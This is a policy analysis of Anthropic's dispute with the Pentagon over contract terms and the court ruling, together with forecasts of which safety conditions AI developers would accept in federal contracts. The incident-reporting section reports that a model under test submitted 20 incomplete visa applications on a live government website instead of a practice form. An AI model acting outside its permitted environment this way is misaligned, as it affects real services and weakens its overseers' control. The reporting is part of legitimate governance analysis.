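Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion and that the law therefore does not cover a supplier that openly states and enforces its restrictions. Her reading better fits the ordinary purpose of a law about supply-chain threats, though the phrase "any person" gives some support to the majority's broader reading.

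Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, which defines a supply-chain risk more narrowly.

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that they would probably agree to rehear it. He relied on reasonable but limited evidence, three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive.

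### What refusing cost Anthropic

The Pentagon agreement was the smallest part of what Anthropic stood to lose. Rao told the court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and Anthropic cited these possible losses in seeking quick relief, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. His estimate depended on how many customers would take the broadest view of the ban and stop using Claude altogether.

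Anthropic gave its customers a more reassuring account. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the designation applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and did not affect the vast majority of customers. Both accounts could be true, because a narrow designation can still frighten companies it doesn't cover. But Anthropic had good reason to play down the damage when addressing customers and to stress it in court.

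Some customers did react. Fortune (2026) quoted Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, as saying that businesses had put "pencils down" on Claude projects. Lightsource reported that defense contractors were dropping the technology. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

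Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) noted that by September Anthropic was claiming the designation had already cost it billions. The company's annualized revenue nevertheless more than tripled between March and the third quarter. This doesn't disprove the claim, since revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute. But Mowshowitz, who found third-quarter growth disappointing, blamed weaker models, a data-retention problem and possibly the time of year, and did not mention the blacklist.

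In the prospectus for its November share offering, Anthropic warned investors that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the government's actions (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also listed changes in the government's view of the company as a risk of selling to agencies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings show what Anthropic thought possible, not what it expected.

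The prospectus also describes a government action outside procurement. In June, the Commerce Department put export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions. Even if they had no link to the Pentagon dispute, they show why a developer might value good relations with the government far more than its federal sales.

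The power to punish refusal also changes the participation condition, which assumed that a firm could turn down a clause and lose only its federal surplus. Castermere, the large hypothetical software company, nets $130 million a year from federal sales and would refuse a clause that cost it $200 million, if it couldn't negotiate or build a separate version. Now suppose that refusing would also lead nervous customers to cancel $100 million of profitable business:

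| Castermere's choice | Yearly result |
|---|---|
| Never sell to the government | $0 |
| Sell, then accept the clause | −$70 million |
| Sell, then refuse the clause | −$100 million |

Once Castermere is a supplier, it signs even though the clause makes federal work unprofitable, because it would be punished for refusing. An outsider who saw it sign might conclude that the clause was harmless. If Castermere had foreseen this, it would not have become a supplier. Punishing refusal can therefore make existing suppliers accept a clause while deterring new ones.

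Henderson similarly argued that Anthropic's likely replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling had increased uncertainty for contractors. Neither had evidence that a company had stayed away as a result, though it would be early to expect any.

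### What the other developers signed

Anthropic's rivals accepted the Pentagon's basic demand, and some obtained softer wording on the same two subjects.

| Developer | Use allowed | Limits on weapons and surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (offer rejected) | All lawful uses except two | No lethal autonomous warfare; no mass surveillance of Americans |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Human control of weapons where law or policy requires it; no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |
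| xAI | All lawful uses | None reported |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Reportedly, a statement that the model isn't intended for either use without proper human oversight |

xAI agreed to the standard for classified systems days before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the president's order and published some of the text. After criticism, including from its own staff, it added the explicit sentence on domestic surveillance a few days later. It also kept control of its own safety software and planned to have cleared employees involved in the deployment. Google's agreement followed in the spring, according to press reports, and gave the company no veto over lawful military decisions.

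OpenAI said that its agreement protected the same principles as Anthropic's terms, but the weapons clauses differ in an important way. Anthropic wanted to forbid a use even if the law allowed it, while under OpenAI's wording, law and Pentagon policy determine when a human must be in control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, Anthropic's limit would not change, but OpenAI's probably would. OpenAI's practical safeguards may matter more than the wording, but outsiders can't see how they work on a classified network.

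The Pentagon thus lost access to one leading model but kept access to several others. That weakens the warning that a demanding clause will leave the government without good AI, at least as long as developers don't all object to the same terms. It also suggests that a company refusing on principle may only shift the work to another company. Some employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic by filing a brief in their personal capacity.

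### Google's earlier withdrawals, and the limits of the comparison

Google had faced a similar choice in 2018. Thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and the company decided not to renew its contract. That October it also withdrew from bidding on a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it lacked. The second reason is an ordinary procurement barrier, so the principles may not fully explain the withdrawal.

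Google's withdrawal didn't last. It won a share of the Pentagon's next big cloud program in 2022, and in February 2025 it removed from its principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Other companies continued the Maven work in the meantime. A developer's refusal can reflect its staff, its leaders and current politics as much as the wording of a clause, and all of these change.

Revenue alone can't explain Anthropic's refusal either. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A director could therefore defend giving up a profitable contract more easily than a director of an ordinary company could. Anthropic had also just raised $30 billion,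 so it could afford to give up the contract.

The Anthropic case is hard to apply to safety conditions, mainly because the Pentagon was demanding fewer restrictions. Anthropic refused to remove limits it considered necessary for safety, which gives no reason to think it would refuse a clause requiring tests or incident reports. It also did not choose to leave the market. It offered to keep supplying the Pentagon on its own terms and sued when the government excluded it, so the case is closer to a failed negotiation than to deterrence in the strict sense.

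Over several months of bargaining, Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions, then risked far more than $200 million to keep those two. Developers could similarly resist a safety condition that overrode their own policies on what their models may do, even if complying cost almost nothing.

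## Which safety conditions developers would accept or refuse

Most leading AI developers would probably sign a federal contract that required them to publish a safety framework, report incidents or let the government test their models, because they already do most of this. They would probably refuse to certify that a model is safe, or to let a contract with one agency determine when they can release the model to everyone else. The fourth premise of the deterrence argument, that safety conditions resemble the clauses reformers complain about, is therefore true of only some conditions.

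The forecasts below cover Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The percentages are rough judgments based mainly on what these companies have done so far.

| Condition | Most likely response | Chance that at least three of the five sign it as written |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Accept | 95% |
| Allow government testing before delivery | Accept | 85% |
| Report incidents | Accept | 80% |
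| Give evaluators deep access to models or weights | Renegotiate | 25% |
| Change training or delay release for all customers | Renegotiate a short delay, refuse the rest | 10% |
| Certify that a model is safe | Refuse | 5% |

### What developers already do

A safety condition burdens a developer only to the extent that it adds to existing duties and habits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tests models for national security risks before their release. Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing agreements since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and the two older agreements were revised to match the administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Meta was not among the five companies. By May 2026, CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some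 of them on unreleased models, and developers were supplying versions with weaker guardrails for the tests, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 added a second voluntary arrangement. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text, which works like this:

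1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

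The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. A May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The White House discussed the resulting framework with developers on August 4 but decided not to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies at the meeting, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

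Other duties are legally binding. California requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. New York has a similar law. In 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report, August 2026 Edition* (2026). Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

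In one of the few open refusals, Meta declined in July 2025 to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice on complying with the AI Act, citing legal uncertainty. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Meta stayed in the EU market and remained bound by the Act.

Congress could remove the state duties. A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this could cover all three state frontier laws. But the draft also includes many of the same safety provisions as those laws.

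The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill with sponsors from both parties, would instead create stricter duties for developers everywhere in the country. The duties depend on size, measured over the previous three years:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model above a set amount of computing power | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
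| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also pay a licensed outside organization for continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as still in committee. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. If it became law, a contract clause with the same requirements would add almost no burden for large developers.

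### Proposals to tie federal sales to testing

In May 2026 the administration was considering a plan to make the Pentagon safety-test the AI models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The plan would have been close to a general safety condition on public purchasing, but the executive order issued a month later did not include it. The order's disclaimer wouldn't necessarily prevent an agency from adopting a similar rule for its own purchases, since a developer could still release a model that the agency declined to buy.

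No leading developer seems to have taken a clear public position on the May plan. Their behavior in related talks suggests that they would rather bargain than leave the federal market. In August, technology companies were pitching ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). In September, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, although Trump has called it "morally binding".

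A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wants the act to cover the containment of models. Both proposals concern developers generally, but an agency could write either one into a contract.

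### The six conditions

#### Publish and follow a safety framework

A safety framework explains how a developer looks for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. All five developers have published one. An agency can rely on the same document, so developers don't need to write a separate version for the government, and there is almost no effect on their commercial business.

A contract that requires a developer to follow its own framework creates a new liability. If the developer ignores the framework while certifying compliance, the broken promise could become a false claim. Developers can reduce that risk by writing vaguer promises, so agencies have good reason to specify minimum contents for the frameworks, as the FRONTIER Act would. The added liability is unlikely to make any developer stop selling to the government. The forecast that developers would accept this condition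 is the firmest of the six.

#### Allow government testing before delivery

Four of the five developers already have testing agreements with CAISI. A contract could go further by letting an agency refuse delivery if the model fails. The spillover would stay small if the agency tested only the version it is buying while the developer sold the model to everyone else. The developer's liability would also be low, because the government runs the tests and the developer doesn't have to certify the result.

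Secret standards are the most likely obstacle to developers' acceptance. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The federation proposes outside assessors from federally funded research centers, which don't depend on developers for money. Developers might welcome a second opinion on a failed test, although another review would take time.

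The forecast is fairly firm for tests that take a few weeks and let developers challenge the result, but weaker for a test with an undisclosed pass mark and no deadline.

#### Report incidents

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but the form had failed to load. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The task force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

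A government-only version of this condition would be easy for developers to meet but not very useful. If a developer had to report only incidents in systems it had sold to agencies, the visa applications would not count, because they happened during Anthropic's own testing. A broader duty would also cover the commercial business, but state and EU law already require developers to report serious incidents.

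Developers would probably bargain over definitions and deadlines. The FRONTIER Act covers "loss of control" of a model, and people could disagree about whether 20 stray visa forms qualify. Its 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. A deadline that ran from the incident itself would be much harsher, since a developer may not notice the incident for weeks.

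Reports can also create liability because regulators and plaintiffs can use them as evidence. In November the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. An agency that offered similar protection in its contracts could expect more companies to sign, and would probably get more honest reports. GSA's seven-day notice of weaker guardrails will be an early test of the forecast, but only for a narrow kind of event.

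#### Give evaluators deep access

Ordinary testing means asking a model questions and studying its answers. Deep access could mean examining the model's internal workings, retraining it to see what it can do, reading records of its training, or holding a copy of its weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying the developer.

Developers already give CAISI access to models with reduced safeguards, but handing over weights would be a much larger step. A separate government copy may have nearly the same weights as the commercial model, so its theft could hurt the developer's whole business. The added liability under the contract is small compared with that potential loss.

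Under the FRONTIER Act, outside auditors could access whatever records, staff and systems they reasonably needed, but the developer could require them to work on its premises and forbid copying. Developers would probably accept a similar compromise for a small number of vetted evaluators, since they already put models on sensitive government networks. For example, the companies in NTD's *Pentagon Forges Partnership With Leading AI Companies* agreed to support military systems up to what one Pentagon document calls top secret.

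Most of the concern disappears for models whose weights anyone can download. Meta could give evaluators the weights of its open models at no risk, though it might still object to letting them see its training records. The forecast that the parties would renegotiate is fairly firm for closed models, but the terms they would settle on are hard to predict.

#### Certify that a model is safe

Signing an unqualified certificate of safety would carry great legal risk for a developer. Developers publish model cards describing ways their own models fail, and a plaintiff could cite the card to argue that the developer knew the certificate was false. If a court agreed and decided that a model bought for $200 million was therefore worthless to the government, triple damages would come to $600 million. Private customers could also cite the certificate in their own lawsuits.

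Even the FRONTIER Act does not go this far. The outside assessor would certify that its report was accurate and that it was qualified and free of conflicts. It would also have to judge, but not certify, whether the developer's precautions were adequate, which the bill defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. Nobody can calculate that balance with much precision, so a developer required to certify it in a contract would be penalized for a mistaken opinion as if it had misstated a fact.

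A government-only safety certificate could be limited to one version of a model and one use, such as summarizing medical records. This would make it more manageable, but it would still be vague. Developers would much more readily certify that they had run a list of tests, reported every result and fixed the faults named in the contract. We firmly expect them to refuse to certify only that a model is "safe", but we expect them to accept a certificate limited to facts they can check.

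#### Change training or delay release for all customers

This condition would impose the largest direct costs on commercial business. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 5 percent from its third-quarter rate of $67 billion a year, releasing it 30 days late would postpone or lose about $275 million in sales, more than the full value of the company's Pentagon agreement. A 90-day delay would raise that to about $830 million.

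Bargaining cut the executive order's access period from 90 days to 30, which is consistent with this arithmetic. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider including up to 30 days of government access in their release plans. The actual delay may be shorter, because the government can use the model while the developer finishes its own tests.

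A separate government version of a model avoids most of the cost if the agency wants only extra filters or further training on top of the existing model. It doesn't help if the agency wants different data in the original training run, because the developer would have to train a second model from scratch. Liability would depend on how the condition is worded, since compliance with a fixed waiting period is easier to verify than compliance with a promise to train a model "responsibly."

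Developers would therefore probably refuse open-ended control over training, but some might accept a short wait, especially if rivals had to wait too. The evidence that some would accept a wait is thin because the only comparable arrangement is voluntary.

### Why the forecasts could be wrong

Developers might accept a broader set of conditions for financial reasons. A testing program that cost $5 million a year would take less than 0.01 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its latest rate. A developer that refused could also lose the work to a competitor, as happened in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. That risk depends on competitors being willing to sign. If none of them would certify that a model is safe, a developer could refuse to do so without giving anyone an advantage.

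Large revenues and a small federal share also make refusal affordable, although a developer that refuses may still damage its relations with the government.

Developers may also worry that a contract term will become a rule for everyone. A developer could accept a harmless condition on one contract and later find it in federal law or in every state's purchasing rules. The worry is reasonable, since companies were publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before California required large developers to do so. It matters most for new duties, because a developer has little reason to refuse a clause for fear that it will become law if it is already law in California.

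Official discretion is a more serious concern. A memorandum of June 6, 2026 lets the government end contracts with suppliers that have repeatedly acted in ways "inconsistent with" administration policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes federal AI policy as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. A developer might refuse a safety test it might otherwise accept if it thought the agency could use the results as a pretext to act against it.

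Agencies may also be too dependent on a model to enforce their conditions. More than 1.3 million Pentagon employees have used the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil. An official who removed a popular model over a late incident report would have to explain the disruption to its users. Having several suppliers on one platform makes the threat of removal more credible, but moving people's work to another model still takes time.

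A developer is more likely to sign if the agency depends on it, because it expects the agency to overlook violations. The condition could then deter no developers but add very little safety, and it would look like a success if judged by the number of signatures.

### Smaller developers and resellers

The forecasts apply poorly to a small developer, which may have none of the existing duties. A condition copied from existing law can therefore cost the largest companies little but be prohibitive for their smaller competitors. Suppose an agency requires a yearly safety audit that costs $1.5 million. A large developer that already pays for one under Illinois law can send the agency the same report. A small developer exempt from that law would have to pay the full $1.5 million, and it would leave if its surplus from federal work was only $1 million before the audit.

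The FRONTIER Act's size thresholds would exempt smaller companies from audits but not from incident reporting. An agency could do the same, or pay for the audit itself. Government testing is easier on small developers than a requirement to hire an outside assessor, because it mainly takes up staff time. But if a small company's model is as dangerous as a large company's, paying for the test is better than waiving it.

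Larkfield, the invented software firm that rents a frontier model for its scheduling assistant, can give the agency a link to the model developer's safety framework and report incidents in its own product, but it can't certify facts about the developer's training or let anyone inspect the weights. If the contract required either, Larkfield would have to remove the assistant or give up the sale, even if the developer had no objection.

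CAISI could test each model once and let every reseller rely on the result, but that would work only if Larkfield used the model as tested. If Larkfield changed the model's instructions or connected it to patient records, the agency would still need to test the finished product, though Larkfield could help with that test.

### When losing a supplier is the purpose

Some conditions are supposed to turn suppliers away. If an agency requires a model to resist a known attack, and a developer stays out because its model can't, the condition has screened out a product the agency shouldn't buy. This is still deterrence in the strict sense, so the number of suppliers lost doesn't show whether a condition is a mistake. The agency also needs to know whether those suppliers were less safe than the ones that remained.

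A condition with a high fixed cost selects developers by size rather than safety. The small developer that couldn't afford the $1.5 million audit might have had the safest model available. Conditions that create liability can be worse, because a careful company may understand the risk better and so be more likely to refuse.

Suppose two developers each earn a surplus of $40 million a year from federal work. An agency asks them to certify that their models are safe, and a false certificate would cost the developer $500 million. One developer has tested its model thoroughly and knows how it can fail. The other has done less testing and is overconfident.

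| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Real yearly chance of a successful claim | 10% | 20% |
| The developer's own estimate | 10% | 2% |
| Expected liability, by its own estimate | $50 million | $10 million |
| Surplus after that liability | −$10 million | $30 million |
| Decision | Refuses | Signs |

The agency loses the safer supplier and keeps the one that is twice as likely to face a successful claim. The False Claims Act also covers reckless certifications, but this liability helps only if the careless developer understands its risk before signing.

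The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause is not a safety condition, but it similarly pushed out the developer that wanted the strictest limits. A developer can be strict about weapons and surveillance without being more careful in every other respect. Still, an official would have had little basis for assuming that the departing supplier was the unsafe one.

The agency in the example could instead require both developers to run the same tests and certify only that they had reported the results in full. The careful developer already has the results, so it would be very unlikely to make a false claim. The careless one would have to run the tests, forgo the contract or lie about a fact that an auditor could check.
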